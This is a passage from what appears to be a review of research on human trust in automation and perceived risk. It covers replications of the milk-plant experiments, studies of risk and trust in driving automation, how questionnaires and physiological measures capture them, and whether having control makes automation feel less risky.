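Dependability also ranked highest when Lee used the questionnaire in a driving simulator. But among the engineering students, its value fell from 0.71 to 0.24 during training, then rose to 0.81 in the main experiment. Lee wonders whether faith temporarily replaced it because the students felt they now understood the whole plant. It is just as likely that the results were unstable because there were only ten students.

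*Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with the rebuilt plant, the second with engineering students. In both, dependability was the best predictor at first, and predictability and faith contributed later. This order matched neither the one Muir proposed nor the one she and Moray found. These experiments should probably not count as two more replications, because the paper and the thesis may well share participants. Jieun Lee co-wrote the paper, and the thesis says that its analysis of the engineering students draws partly on it.

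The replication atlas of FORRT, an open-science project, lists one replication of *Trust in automation. Part II*, the published version of Lee's first study, and classifies it as failed. That label is fair for the order of the predictors, but some of the other findings replicated better than it suggests.

In Lee's first study, operators' overall trust in the pump averaged 83 out of 100 when the display was accurate and 75 when it had a variable fault, though the faulty display had no significant effect on their performance score. Operators scored lower on performance with a constant control fault (91) than with a variable one (95), but control faults as a whole had no significant effect on overall trust. The engineering students showed the same pattern, with trust depending on what the display showed and output depending on what the pump did.

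This may be the most useful result from the milk-plant experiments for understanding perceived risk, although nobody measured perceived risk in them. People can only react to the signs they see, so they may lose more trust in a machine with a jittery gauge than in one with an accurate gauge and a real fault, even though only the second machine spoils the milk.

Distrust again spread between the pump's display and its control, but only among the engineering students. Their trust in the control fell from 81 to 69 when the display had a variable fault, and their trust in the display fell from 71 to 64 when the control had a constant fault. Lee's first study found no significant effects of this kind.

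The result for competence held up less well. In the original study, competence explained overall trust better than responsibility did in all but one version of the plant. In Lee's first study, responsibility was the better predictor in eight of the nine versions, and it was usually better among the engineering students too. I would not conclude much from this reversal, because the questions about competence and responsibility are so similar.

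The link between trust and use was weaker as well. Across the 324 ratings in Lee's first study, overall trust and time on automatic had a correlation of 0.31, so one accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. Among the engineering students the correlation was 0.09, too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the reason is that people did not adjust their use by degrees, and an operator who has settled on one mode will stay in it while her trust rises and falls. In the fault-free plant, the engineering students' average use was 30 per cent with a standard deviation of 48.3, which is possible only if three of the ten left the pump on automatic for the entire run and the other seven never used it. In Lee's first study, three people used only manual control and three used only automatic.

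### Why the results differ

Small samples may be enough to explain the disagreement about faith. If six people's ratings show a correlation of 0.8, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.98. With so few people, two or three unusual operators can determine which rating ranks first. The replications were only slightly larger, with nine and ten people. Dependability ranked first at seven of the eight stages in Lee's two studies, which is some evidence for its importance, but the same few people supplied the ratings at every stage.

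The ratings also overlap. An operator who can count on the pump can usually foresee what it will do, so she marks both lines in about the same place. The variance inflation factor measures this overlap, and it reaches 10 when the other ratings predict nine-tenths of the variation in a rating. In Lee's first study, predictability and dependability passed that limit at two of the four stages, and Lee then analysed them separately. After the first training session, predictability and faith together accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in trust, and dependability alone for 80 per cent. Dependability may have predicted trust well partly because its question, about counting on the pump, comes closest to asking about trust itself.

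Lee also had to rebuild the plant without all of its original settings. The default flow was 20 litres a second in the new version, but 80 on the screen pictured in the original paper. A 10 per cent fault was therefore 2 litres a second instead of 8, and a typical variable fault was less than half a litre, which is easy to miss. Nine of the twelve participants in Lee's first study knew that something was wrong, but they couldn't say how control faults differed from display faults. The lower flow could well explain why control faults had so little effect on trust. It is less clear why it would have put dependability ahead of faith, particularly in training, before the faults began.

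Culture is another possible explanation. The original participants were in Canada and the later ones in Japan, and Lee cites research by Yamagishi and Yamagishi in which Japanese people showed less general trust in others than Americans did. But lower general trust would presumably lower all the ratings without changing their order. Translation might explain more. Lee put the questionnaire into Japanese, and if the Japanese wording for dependability is closer to the wording for trust than the English was, that alone will make the two ratings agree more closely.

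Lee's preferred explanation is that people have changed. Automation was much rarer in the 1980s, so beginners then had to take a leap of faith, while someone who has grown up with it may ask from the start whether a machine can do its job. The heavy use of the automatic pump in the first study seems to fit, but familiarity with automation can't explain why the engineering students, who were of the same generation and at the same university as the first study's participants, used the pump less than half as much. No one has run the rebuilt plant with people who differ in their experience of automation but are otherwise alike, which would be the obvious test.

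Low self-confidence may better explain the use of the automatic pump. Many participants in Lee's first study found the plant difficult and expected to score higher in automatic mode. Nearly all the engineering students wanted to use the automatic pump after first trying it, but about half had switched to manual control by the time of the experiment. Their confidence had grown with practice. The original operators could also earn a bonus, which may have given them more reason to master manual control.

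Finally, nobody in these experiments had to trust the pump with their own safety, and the worst that could happen was burnt milk or a crashed simulation. Lee suggests that the lack of danger could affect which basis of trust matters most, and points to a study of rail operators, for whom predictability was important. That may be true of laboratory studies in general, but it can't explain why the replications differed from the original, since all of them were simulations. The lack of danger matters more when applying the results to perceived risk.

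## How is perceived risk related to trust, and how is it measured?

Nobody in the milk-plant experiments was in danger, so the operators' trust ratings can't show how risky a machine seemed to them. Even in a car, trust and perceived risk can change independently. A driver who turns from a quiet street onto a motorway may trust her car's lane centering as much as before and still feel in more danger.

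### Danger in the situation and danger in the system

Li, Holthausen and colleagues (2019), in *No Risk No Trust*, asked people about two kinds of perceived risk. Situational risk is how dangerous the circumstances are, and relational risk is how dangerous it is to depend on the system. Black ice raises situational risk whether the driver or the system is in control. A camera that often loses the lane markings raises relational risk, which the driver can remove by switching the system off.

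In one of two studies, the researchers designed nine driving scenarios to find out what people base these judgements on. Participants distinguished levels of risk by the type of traffic and by whether vehicles behaved abnormally. The other study varied the driving situation and an introduction that described how reliable the automation was. Participants reported the most trust and the least relational risk when they had read about a highly reliable system and were driving in a low-risk situation.

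It makes sense that the situation affected relational risk. Suppose lane centering loses the lane equally often on any road, but on an empty road one loss in 500 ends in an injury, while in dense traffic one in 20 does. Relying on the system is then 25 times as dangerous in dense traffic, even though the system is just as reliable there. However, participants also thought the automation itself was more reliable in the low-risk situation. They may have expected it to make fewer mistakes in easy traffic, or feeling at ease may have influenced all their answers.

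Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker (2022) reviewed the small amount of research on risk and trust in automation. They found that relational risk had a strong negative relationship with trust, and that situational risk affected behavioural trust, meaning what people did with the automation. The result for relational risk is unsurprising, because thinking it dangerous to depend on a system is nearly the same as distrusting it. Situational risk is therefore the better test of whether trust and perceived risk are separate judgements.

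### How risk and trust might be connected

Stuck and colleagues conclude from the main theories of trust that people need trust only when there is some risk, or when they think there is. Risk is therefore a precondition of trust, but this leaves open whether trust rises or falls as danger increases. It also makes trust hard to study in laboratories, where nobody can get hurt. According to *How Can I Trust You*, many simulator studies put money at stake, for example by paying people for correct decisions. Losing a bonus is a real risk, but people may not respond to it as they would to the risk of a crash.

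Mayer and colleagues thought that people weigh trust against perceived risk and rely on the other party if trust is greater. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) model this decision in *Trust Us*, using the example of a driver whose navigation system suggests another route to work. She considers how likely she is to be late if she follows the advice, which reflects how trustworthy she thinks the system is. She also considers how likely she is to be late if she stays on her current route, which they call perceived risk.

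Perceived risk in this model is therefore the risk of not using the machine, so higher perceived risk makes people more willing to rely on it. If an accident has blocked every lane, even a mediocre navigation system may be worth following. Mayer and colleagues instead treat risk as a threshold that trust has to exceed, so higher risk makes people less willing to rely on the machine. Both effects can occur on the same drive, as when fog makes lane centering more dangerous and the driver's tiredness makes steering by hand more dangerous. To interpret a report that "perceived risk" increased or reduced the use of a system, readers need to know which risk the researchers asked about.

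In the model, someone can also judge a system correctly and still rely on it when she shouldn't. If the driver underestimates her own ability to find a route, she may follow advice she knows is poor, and calibrating her trust in the system would not help.

Other researchers treat perceived risk as a cause or a result of trust. Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, found some earlier models in which trust predicted perceived safety and others in which perceived safety predicted trust. They chose the second direction for their own survey. Of its 1,137 usable responses, about 600 included answers to the questions on trust and safety. Perceived safety strongly predicted trust, with a standardised coefficient of 0.69, but was related to how much people used the automation only indirectly, through trust.

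But a survey taken at a single time can't show which came first. The researchers assumed the direction of the effect, and a model with the direction reversed might fit the answers just as well. They measured perceived safety by asking drivers whether they felt safe, relaxed and free of anxiety most of the time, but a driver can be relaxed either because she thinks a crash is unlikely or because she isn't thinking about crashes.

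Recent studies still disagree about whether perceived risk affects trust or trust affects perceived risk. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) puts risk first. Its 70 participants watched recorded drives by automated cars, with or without errors, and received high, low or no risk information. The researchers tested whether emotions mediated the effects of risk and errors on trust. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), a study of AI that supports decisions in areas such as finance, tests a model in which human-like design affects trust, which in turn affects how risky the AI seems. Both directions are plausible. A driver who hears that a road is dangerous may start looking for faults in her car, and a driver who has just seen the car fail to detect a cyclist may start to find the road dangerous.

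Trust and perceived risk may be nearly the same judgement. *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation* (He, Stapel and colleagues, 2022) reports a simulator experiment with merging and braking vehicles in which the two correlated highly and had similar determinants. Part of such a correlation can arise because a trust questionnaire can include questions about risk. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) describes a six-item scale of situational trust in which one item is about risk, so the trust score partly measures perceived risk.

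### What would tell these accounts apart

Researchers would have to change the danger of the road and the quality of the system separately, and measure trust, perceived risk and reliance each time. The accounts lead to different expectations:

| How risk and trust are connected | The road becomes more dangerous, but the system works as well as before | The system becomes less reliable on the same road |
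|---|---|---|
| Risk is a precondition of trust | Trust matters more to what people do, but need not rise or fall | Lower trust matters only if people have something to lose |
| People weigh risk against trust | Trust stays the same, but reliance may change | Trust and reliance fall |
| Perceived risk lowers trust | Perceived risk rises, then trust falls | Perceived risk rises, then trust falls |
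| Low trust raises perceived risk | Any rise in perceived risk does not come from trust | Trust falls, then perceived risk rises |
| They are the same judgement | Both change together | Both change together |

*Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* comes close to such a test. Participants judged scenarios that varied in how risky the drive was and in whether the car performed well or failed. When the car was reliable, the riskiness of the situation had little or no effect on trust. When the car failed, trust was lower in riskier situations, apparently because people judged a failure more harshly when more was at stake. This pattern is hard to explain if trust and perceived risk are the same judgement. It also fits the picture-recognition task of Yang and colleagues, in which an aid's mistake reduced trust more if it led to a wrong answer.

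Perello-March, Burns and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Drivers Perceive Risks During Automated Driving Scenarios*, found that perceived risk and trust were both high after a simulated crash. The 20 participants whose data they analysed sat in a simulated Level 4 car for about five minutes, knowing they would not have to take over. At the end, a lorry slid sideways towards them at 60 miles an hour, and the car swerved and hit a garden fence. The median risk rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5.5 for the accident and 3 for the other driving. Yet average trust in the car rose from 4.28 before the drive to 4.72 after it.

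The participants may have blamed the lorry for the danger and credited the car for swerving. The crash may also have reduced trust, but by less than the earlier minutes of good driving had raised it. Nobody rated trust just before the crash, so this cannot be ruled out. In either case, people who had just reported a high risk trusted the car more than they had at the start.

These results are evidence against treating perceived risk as the inverse of trust. They don't show whether perceived risk changes trust or the reverse. To find out, researchers would need to ask people about both repeatedly, at intervals short enough to see which changes first.

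### What the questionnaires ask

Perello-March and colleagues and the road study described below both used the trust scale that Jian, Bisantz and colleagues proposed in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998). Jian and colleagues grouped the words from their rating study into clusters of similar meaning and turned these into 12 statements, which people rate from 1 to 7. Five express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive. The other seven are mostly favourable, for example that the system is dependable, and one is about familiarity with the system.

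Only one of the scale's 12 items mentions harm: "The system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome". Another is about whether the system provides security. None covers how dangerous the circumstances are, how likely an accident is or how serious it would be. If a researcher averages the items, a driver who goes from being completely sure the system is harmless to being completely sure it will injure someone lowers her score by only half a point, as long as her other answers stay the same. A trust score from this scale is therefore a poor substitute for a question about risk. Jian and colleagues also presented the scale as a proposal that still needed validation.

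Perceived risk has no questionnaire in such common use. *How Can I Trust You* lists several things that driving researchers have asked about, including feelings of safety, worry, the probability of an accident and concern about injuring oneself or others. The answers can differ, since a driver may think a crash is very unlikely and still worry about it. Perello-March and colleagues knew of no validated questionnaire for perceived risk in driving, so they wrote two questions themselves. They had decided against the scale that Li and colleagues used, partly because it still needed validation. However, Stuck had developed and validated scales of situational and relational risk for a doctoral thesis completed in 2020.

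Risk ratings may also measure different parts of perceived risk depending on whether drivers give them during a near miss or afterwards. Perello-March and colleagues cite a video experiment by Borowsky and Oron-Gilad in which drivers paid more attention to how likely a crash was when judging danger in real time, and more to how severe it would be when looking back.

Asking people to rate risk continuously avoids relying on memory, but it gives them another task. He et al. found that continuous ratings in the simulator agreed well with what people said after each event. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) instead infers how perceived risk changes over time from many separate ratings.

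### Measuring perceived risk on the road

Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022), in *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, used these methods on public roads near Delft and Rotterdam. Thirty people drove a Toyota Corolla, partly by hand and partly with adaptive cruise control and steering support. The steering support nudged the car towards the middle of the lane but could not keep it there without the driver. Eighteen had used adaptive cruise control before.

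Every 40 seconds, an experimenter asked the drivers how much they trusted the situation and, when the automation was on, the automation itself. The drivers reported risk by squeezing a small pressure sensor with the right thumb, while a row of lights showed them their rating. The researchers also recorded skin conductance, heart rate and, for the 20 drivers who didn't need their own glasses, pupil size.

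With the automation on, drivers' trust in the situation averaged 84 per cent of the scale and their trust in the automation 75 per cent. Stapel and colleagues attributed the gap to drivers' confidence in themselves. Trust in the situation was slightly lower on the busy motorway than on the quiet one, but trust in the automation did not differ significantly between the roads. This again suggests that people can judge the system separately from its surroundings.

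The questionnaires also showed a strong correlation between trust and perceived risk, but the paper calls it positive in the discussion and negative in the conclusions. A negative correlation is more likely. Drivers with no previous experience of automation reported more trust after the drive than those with experience, and slightly less perceived risk.

Perceived risk also did not reflect a large change in one kind of actual danger. On the quiet motorway, drivers came within 0.8 seconds of the vehicle ahead about 81 times an hour when driving by hand and about 11 times an hour with the automation on, yet they reported no significant difference in risk. Driving too close is a hidden danger because it does no harm until the vehicle in front brakes.

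The physical and behavioural measures did worse on the road than He and colleagues had found in the simulator:

| Measure | Simulator, He and colleagues | Road, Stapel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous rating | Agreed with ratings after each event | Only 8 of 30 drivers had no difficulty with it |
| Braking | Indicated high perceived risk and low trust | Drivers reported risk in 6.5% of strong braking events |
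| Pupil size | Followed perceived risk in the most critical events | No visible response when drivers reported risk |
| Heart rate | Rose during events, but no more in critical ones | No visible response when drivers reported risk |
| Skin conductance | Not reported | Clearest response, but distinguishable from baseline in fewer than half of events |

Fifteen of the drivers on the road sometimes forgot to press the sensor, and 15 sometimes pressed it late, so the figure of 6.5 per cent for strong braking is probably too low. But much of the braking was unrelated to danger. Strong braking on the curvy road rose from 44 to 69 times an hour with the automation on, because drivers braked to switch it off before roundabouts. Braking is a much better sign of alarm in a simulator where the researchers stage every hazard.

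Other behaviour was also hard to interpret. Drivers disagreed with the steering support about three times a minute but reported risk in only 2.9 per cent of these conflicts. They kept a foot on or above the pedals for about two-thirds of the time that cruise control was on, and moving it away was not associated with changes in their trust.

Skin conductance rises when the sweat glands become more active, as they do under stress. On average, reported risk peaked about 2.4 seconds before the car was braking hardest, and skin conductance peaked about a second after reported risk. Because skin conductance peaked before the hardest braking, the response probably came from noticing the danger and not from the effort of braking. At least a quarter of all events produced no skin conductance response.

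Skin conductance also responds to things other than danger. Although drivers did not report more risk when the automation was on, their skin conductance suggested more arousal, perhaps simply because supervising takes effort. *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust* found that partly automated driving increased both monitoring demands and physiological workload among young men. Brain measurements are similarly ambiguous. Perello-March and colleagues found more oxygenated blood in several areas at the front of the brain during the simulated crash, but they link activity in the same areas to attention, distrust and the control of emotion.

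A car that monitors its driver has to recognise each risk event as it happens, so it can't average over many events to bring out a weak signal. Stapel and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise risk events from ten-second samples of skin conductance, heart rate and pupil size. It correctly identified 59 per cent of the samples with a risk event and 64 per cent of those without one. If 50 out of 1,000 such samples on an ordinary drive contained a risk event, the network would catch about 29 of them and raise about 345 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 13 would be real.

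## Does having control make automation feel less risky?

Ratings and physical signals may show when a driver feels in danger, but not what would make her feel safer. Control is an obvious candidate, but researchers have used the word in several ways. It can mean that the driver steers and brakes herself, that she can override the car while it drives, or that she feels capable of using the car, even one without a steering wheel.

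### Control in the psychology of risk

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of various activities with their benefits. He estimated that, for the same benefit, the public accepts about a thousand times more risk from activities people choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them. Starr used accident statistics, so he measured how much risk people accepted, not how dangerous they thought the activities were. Choice also differs from control, since an airline passenger chooses to fly but can't influence the plane.

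*The Influence of Feelings While Driving Regular Cars* (Raue, D'Ambrosio and colleagues, 2019) describes how the psychologist Paul Slovic asked people to judge a range of hazards and found that their judgements fell along two dimensions, dread and the unknown. Dread combines a perceived lack of control with the potential for catastrophe and death. The unknown combines newness, a lack of scientific knowledge, and effects that people can't see or that take a long time to appear. The more dreaded and unknown a hazard is, the riskier the public thinks it is. Ordinary driving is familiar and not dreaded, so people think it fairly safe, although more than 37,000 people died in American car crashes in 2016.

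Slovic compared different hazards, and the ones people can't control are often also the ones that could kill thousands at once. So his result doesn't show how much of the dread comes from the lack of control. A self-driving car takes control from its passenger, but a single crash would kill only a few people. Research that applies Slovic's approach to these cars doesn't always include control. For example, Park, Kim and Moon (2025), in *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars*, surveyed 2,000 South Koreans about perceived risk, benefit, trust, knowledge and image.

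Ellen Langer (1975) coined the term "illusion of control" for people's tendency to expect more success than the odds warrant when they have a part in the outcome. In one of her experiments, people who had picked their own lottery ticket wanted more than four times as much money to give it up as people who had been handed one. Langer inferred from these asking prices how likely people thought they were to win. Unlike a lottery ticket's chances, a car's safety depends on who controls it, so feeling safer at the wheel is not necessarily an illusion. Frank McKenna (1993) found that people thought an accident more likely when they were passengers than when they were driving. This is correct for people who drive better than their friends, but it can't be correct for everyone.

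Horswill and McKenna (1999), in *The effect of perceived control on risk taking*, showed 96 drivers videos of traffic and told half to imagine they were driving and half to imagine they were passengers. Starkey and Charlton (2020), in *The role of control in risk perception on rural roads*, report that those who imagined driving wanted to go 9.97 kilometres per hour faster than the car in the video, while those who imagined being passengers wanted to go 6.32 kilometres per hour faster. The groups did not differ significantly in how closely they would follow another car, what gap in traffic they would pull into, or when they would overtake.

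One significant result out of four is weak evidence. If control had no effect, four independent tests at the 5 per cent threshold would still produce at least one significant difference about 19 per cent of the time. Speed is a sensible measure of risk-taking, however. *The development, validation, and application of a video-based technique* (1999) reports that the speeds drivers chose in a video test were related to their involvement in speed-related accidents.

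Horswill and McKenna's result concerns how much risk people were willing to take, and it is uncertain what this implies about how much risk they perceived. Gerald Wilde argued that drivers accept a certain level of risk and adjust their driving to stay near it. If sitting at the wheel made a road feel safer, such a driver would speed up until it felt as risky as before, so a researcher would record more risk-taking but the same perceived risk. People imagining themselves as passengers might also prefer to go slower just because bends are less comfortable for someone who isn't steering.

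### Drivers, passengers and observers

Starkey and Charlton, at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, asked three groups of people to rate risk on a rural route of about 180 kilometres. One group drove the route with a research assistant beside them, another rode as passengers while an assistant drove, and a third watched clips of it on a screen. When a tone sounded at each of 13 places, participants gave a rating from 1 (completely at ease) to 10 (in immediate danger of a serious accident).

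| | Drivers | Passengers | Observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 13 | 10 | 14 |
| Average age | 41 | 34 | 35 |
| Average years with a licence | 23 | 14 | 20 |
| Features mentioned per person when explaining their ratings | 21.5 | 22.9 | 39.7 |
| Correlation of ratings with the official risk score of each place | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

Drivers gave the lowest ratings and observers the highest, a significant difference. But observers differed from drivers in more than control. They sat in a laboratory, couldn't feel the car move, and had nothing to do except look for hazards. Starkey and Charlton also asked them how risky the road was, whereas drivers reported how safe or unsafe they felt. In earlier research on the same roads, people rated photographs as riskier than videos, and videos as riskier than the roads they drove on. Some of the gap may therefore come from watching a screen.

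The comparison between drivers and passengers is more useful, because both groups were on the road. Drivers rated the danger lower, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.075). The drivers were also somewhat older and more experienced. They chose their own speed, which nobody recorded, while the assistant kept to the limit. A driver who slowed down before a bend may have reported less danger because the bend was less dangerous at that speed.

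The three groups differed significantly at only four places, all on straight roads with a good view ahead, and even there drivers and passengers did not differ significantly from each other. If having control reassures people, the gap between drivers and passengers should perhaps be widest on narrow, winding roads, where safety depends most on the person steering. Starkey and Charlton suggest that winding roads made drivers uneasy because the driving was harder, and passengers uneasy because they couldn't control the car. These two effects could cancel out and hide a difference between the groups, but the researchers had no measurement that could separate them.

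There is also no evidence in the ratings that holding the wheel made people better judges of danger. The observers' ratings correlated most strongly with the official risk scores, although with only 13 places, none of the correlations was significant.

Nobody in this study handed control to a machine. Drivers in Stapel and colleagues' Dutch road study did, and they did not report more risk. However, they handed over only part of the driving and kept their full ability to override the system.

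### Do people who like control fear self-driving cars?

If losing control makes automation feel dangerous, the people who value control most should be the most worried. Raue and colleagues surveyed 1,484 American drivers online in 2016. Participants reported how strongly they felt each of 20 emotions when driving an ordinary car, then rated how risky it would be to use a self-driving one. Their ratings of "attentive" and "alert" formed a group separate from the other emotions, which the researchers labelled "control".

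Drivers who felt more attentive and alert thought self-driving cars were slightly riskier. Each additional point on the five-point scale for these feelings of control was associated with a rise of a tenth of a point on the five-point risk scale. Together, all ten predictors, including gender, education and driving experience, explained only 3 per cent of the variation in perceived risk. Raue and colleagues write in their abstract that feelings of control were "inversely related to risk and benefit perception", but in their regression stronger feelings of control were associated with higher perceived risk and lower perceived benefit.

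The researchers suggest that people who value control see a self-driving car as a loss. In support of this, drivers who scored higher on the pair of emotions were also more confident in their driving skills (r = 0.38). But a driver can be alert without feeling in control. On an icy road, she may be extremely alert because she feels that she could lose control at any moment. Attentive drivers may also notice more of what can go wrong on a road, and so expect a computer to have more trouble. The pair of emotions was not significantly related to trust in self-driving cars, or to interest in using one once the researchers had allowed for perceived risk, benefit and trust.

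Weigl, Nees and colleagues (2022), in *Acceptance of automated vehicles*, measured people's desire for control with an established questionnaire. Respondents rate how well 20 statements describe them, such as "I enjoy having control over my own destiny". Two laboratories, at first unaware of each other's work, compared the answers with acceptance of self-driving cars. The correlation was 0.13 among 114 people in Germany and −0.07 among 601 people in the United States, and neither was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the American figure ran from −0.16 to 0.02, and even at the lower end, the desire for control would account for less than 3 per cent of the variation in acceptance.

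The German researchers also tried a shorter version of the acceptance scale, with only the ten statements that clearly belonged together. On this version, people who wanted more control accepted self-driving cars slightly more (r = 0.21). In both countries, men scored higher than women on both acceptance and desire for control, and this difference could hide a negative link between the two. A rough correction for this difference, based on the published averages, moves the American correlation only to about −0.10.

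Other researchers have found a similar contrast between interviews and questionnaires. Weigl and colleagues describe two projects in which some interviewees objected to giving up control, but questionnaire scores for the need or desire for control were unrelated to acceptance. A participant in research by Lee and Kolodge wrote, "I want total control over my vehicle." In two further studies, researchers asked specifically about control over automated vehicles and found no link between the answers and the intention to use the vehicles, though one study found a link with negative attitudes. Syahrivar and colleagues did find the expected negative relation, using modified versions of nine of the 20 statements.

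The results may be weak partly because people can want control over their lives without wanting to steer. A driver who hates to waste time may value a self-driving car because it lets her decide how to spend her commute. Hammond and Horswill, in *The influence of desire for control on drivers' risk-taking behaviour*, used the same 20-statement questionnaire and found that drivers with a high desire for control intended to drive faster and pull out into smaller gaps. The people most willing to take risks at the wheel seem unlikely to be the most alarmed by automation.

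Weigl and colleagues measured acceptance, which depends on price and usefulness as well as perceived risk. Someone who can no longer see well enough to drive may want a self-driving car even if she thinks it is dangerous. Their results are therefore good evidence that a general desire for control is a weak predictor of who will accept these cars, but much weaker evidence about whether it predicts who will find them risky.

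### Cars without a steering wheel

Without a steering wheel and pedals, a passenger can't drive by hand and can't override the car unless the designers add something like a stop button. In the surveys that Weigl and colleagues review, respondents strongly preferred to keep the option of taking back control. Kaszas and Roberts (2023), in *Comfort with varying levels of human supervision in self-driving cars*, cite a survey led by Kyriakidis in which older people were less comfortable with an automated car that had no steering wheel.

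Most of these respondents were imagining a vehicle they had never used. Zoellick (2019) notes that automated shuttles look unfamiliar because they carry many sensors and don't need features such as a steering wheel. In Slovic's terms, such a vehicle is both less controllable and less known, so a nervous passenger may be reacting to either. Researchers could separate the two effects by putting people in otherwise identical cars with a working wheel, a wheel they know is disconnected, or no wheel but a stop button.

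Surveys that compare levels of driving automation have a similar problem, because more than the passenger's control changes between levels. Kaszas and Roberts report that surveys by Rödel and colleagues and by Hewitt and colleagues found more anxiety and less perceived safety at higher levels, especially between Level 4 and Level 5. A Level 5 car gives its passenger less control, but it must also handle every road and all weather that a human driver could. People may doubt that any computer can do that, whether or not they have a steering wheel.

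Kaszas and Roberts analysed a September 2019 survey in which interviewers asked 27,565 people across the European Union how comfortable they would be in a fully automated vehicle under three levels of supervision. The passenger's own control was the same in all three. About 70 per cent would be totally or fairly comfortable with a human operator in the vehicle, 37 per cent with an operator supervising remotely, and 22 per cent with no operator.

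The passenger would have no control in any of these cases, so losing control can't explain the fall in comfort. People apparently care whether somebody can step in, even if it isn't them. They may also feel that an operator on board has a personal interest in avoiding a crash. Comfort covers more than perceived risk, though. Each person also answered all three questions, and the contrast between the questions may have exaggerated the differences in the answers. A minority were more comfortable with less supervision. They were particularly common in Romania, Hungary and Poland, and Kaszas and Roberts suggest that lower trust in other people could be the reason.

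### A human driver or a machine

Passengers in a virtual-reality experiment also preferred a human in charge. Morkute and colleagues (2026), in *When Three Share the Ride*, put 36 people aged 18 to 30 into a simulated car in groups of three. Each group took four ten-minute trips, two with one of its members driving and two with the car driving itself. One trip of each kind involved only taking a motorway exit, while the other included a roadblock and an overturned car. Participants held down a button from when they lost trust until it returned, and filled in a trust questionnaire after each trip.

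| Trip | Time with the button held down | Trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated, motorway exit | 5.57% | 3.71 |
| Automated, roadblock and overturned car | 2.51% | 4.10 |
| Human driver, motorway exit | 1.55% | 4.54 |
| Human driver, roadblock and overturned car | 1.16% | 4.67 |

Passengers trusted a human driver more than the automated car, with average scores of 4.60 and 3.90 across both kinds of trip. The human drivers could not press the button and did not fill in the questionnaire after driving, so the trust scores compare being driven by a person with being driven by a machine. They don't measure how it feels to drive. The button times for the human-driven trips may also be too low, because they leave out the drivers' own doubts.

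The automated car did not drive like a careful human, which may explain much of the difference. Passengers complained that it didn't use its indicators, seemed to go round in circles and stopped for no apparent reason. A human driver could explain a sudden stop. The passengers also talked to one another throughout, so one person's doubts could spread to the others.

Trust in the automated car was lowest on the trip with the least danger. Morkute and colleagues suggest that passengers with no hazard to watch had time to question what the car was doing. On one automated trip, a passenger said of the empty roads, "If there's no other cars around, I'm not really afraid." Passengers can apparently lose trust in a car that is behaving oddly without feeling in danger, so a button that they press when they lose trust is a poor guide to perceived risk.

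### Control and risk-taking in the balloon task

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, studied control with a standard laboratory game. A player earns 0.01 yuan for each pump of an on-screen balloon. She can stop and keep the money, but she earns nothing from a balloon that bursts. More pumps therefore count as more risk-taking.

Their first experiment had 55 students in the final analysis. The students pressed a key for every pump on some balloons, and on others they pressed it once and the computer then pumped every 0.3 seconds. On balloons that didn't burst, they averaged 16.97 pumps by hand and 14.81 under automation, a medium-sized difference. They could stop the inflation at any time in both conditions, so the difference must have come from something other than the power to stop, such as no longer making each pump themselves.

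The extra pumps were not reckless. Each balloon burst at a random point between the 2nd and the 45th pump. If all these points were equally likely, a player who always planned to stop after k pumps would earn on average, in yuan:

E(k) = 0.01 × k × (45 − k) / 44

This gives about 0.102 for 15 pumps, 0.108 for 17, and a maximum of 0.115 for 22 or 23. The students seem to have been too cautious in both conditions, and automation made them more so. The real averages may be a little closer to the best strategy, because counting only unburst balloons leaves out many that students had meant to pump further.

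In the second experiment, with 43 students, Chen and Zhang changed only how inflation began. The computer did all the pumping, now every 0.1 seconds, and the students could still stop it. After each balloon, the students rated from 1 to 7 how much control they had felt over the inflation, a feeling psychologists call the sense of agency.

| Level of automation | How inflation began | Sense of agency | Pumps on unburst balloons |
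|---|---|---|---|
| High | By itself | 3.77 | 20.49 |
| Medium | The student pressed a given key when told to | 4.10 | 21.19 |
| Low | The student pressed a given key at a time of her choice | 4.58 | 21.71 |
| None | The student pressed any key at a time of her choice | 5.12 | No significant difference from the other levels |

Agency fell steadily as automation increased. Risk-taking also fell across three of the levels, but students did not pump significantly more when they could start the balloon exactly as they liked than when it started by itself. The effect was also tiny. At ten pumps a second, the gap between high and low automation is about an eighth of a second, so a slight change in how quickly students pressed the stop key could produce it.

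Chen and Zhang's statistics can't establish their conclusion that the sense of agency fully explains the effect of automation on risk-taking. The students rated their agency after each balloon, so a long, successful inflation may have made them feel more in control. Chen and Zhang also treated every unburst balloon as a separate case, although each student supplied many, which tends to make a result look more certain than it is.

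In the third experiment, 51 students saw a warning on 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the balloons, and knew before each balloon how likely a warning was. With more reliable warnings, their average rose from 32.45 pumps to 34.61 and then to 37.41, and their sense of agency rose from 3.46 to 3.91. Chen and Zhang describe this as more risk-taking, but the students could have pumped more because the warnings made it safer to do so. Each warning appeared when the balloon had reached between 45 and 55 per cent of its capacity, so a student who saw one at the 30th pump could work out that the balloon would last until at least the 54th. Without a warning, she would know only that about half of all balloons burst by the 50th. The students did not burst significantly more balloons when the warnings were more reliable.

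This is one reason risk-taking is only indirect evidence about perceived risk. A person may go further because the danger seems smaller, because it really is smaller, or because she enjoys the game enough to accept more danger. Participants' ratings of how likely the balloon was to burst would have helped separate these explanations, but nobody in the three experiments gave any.

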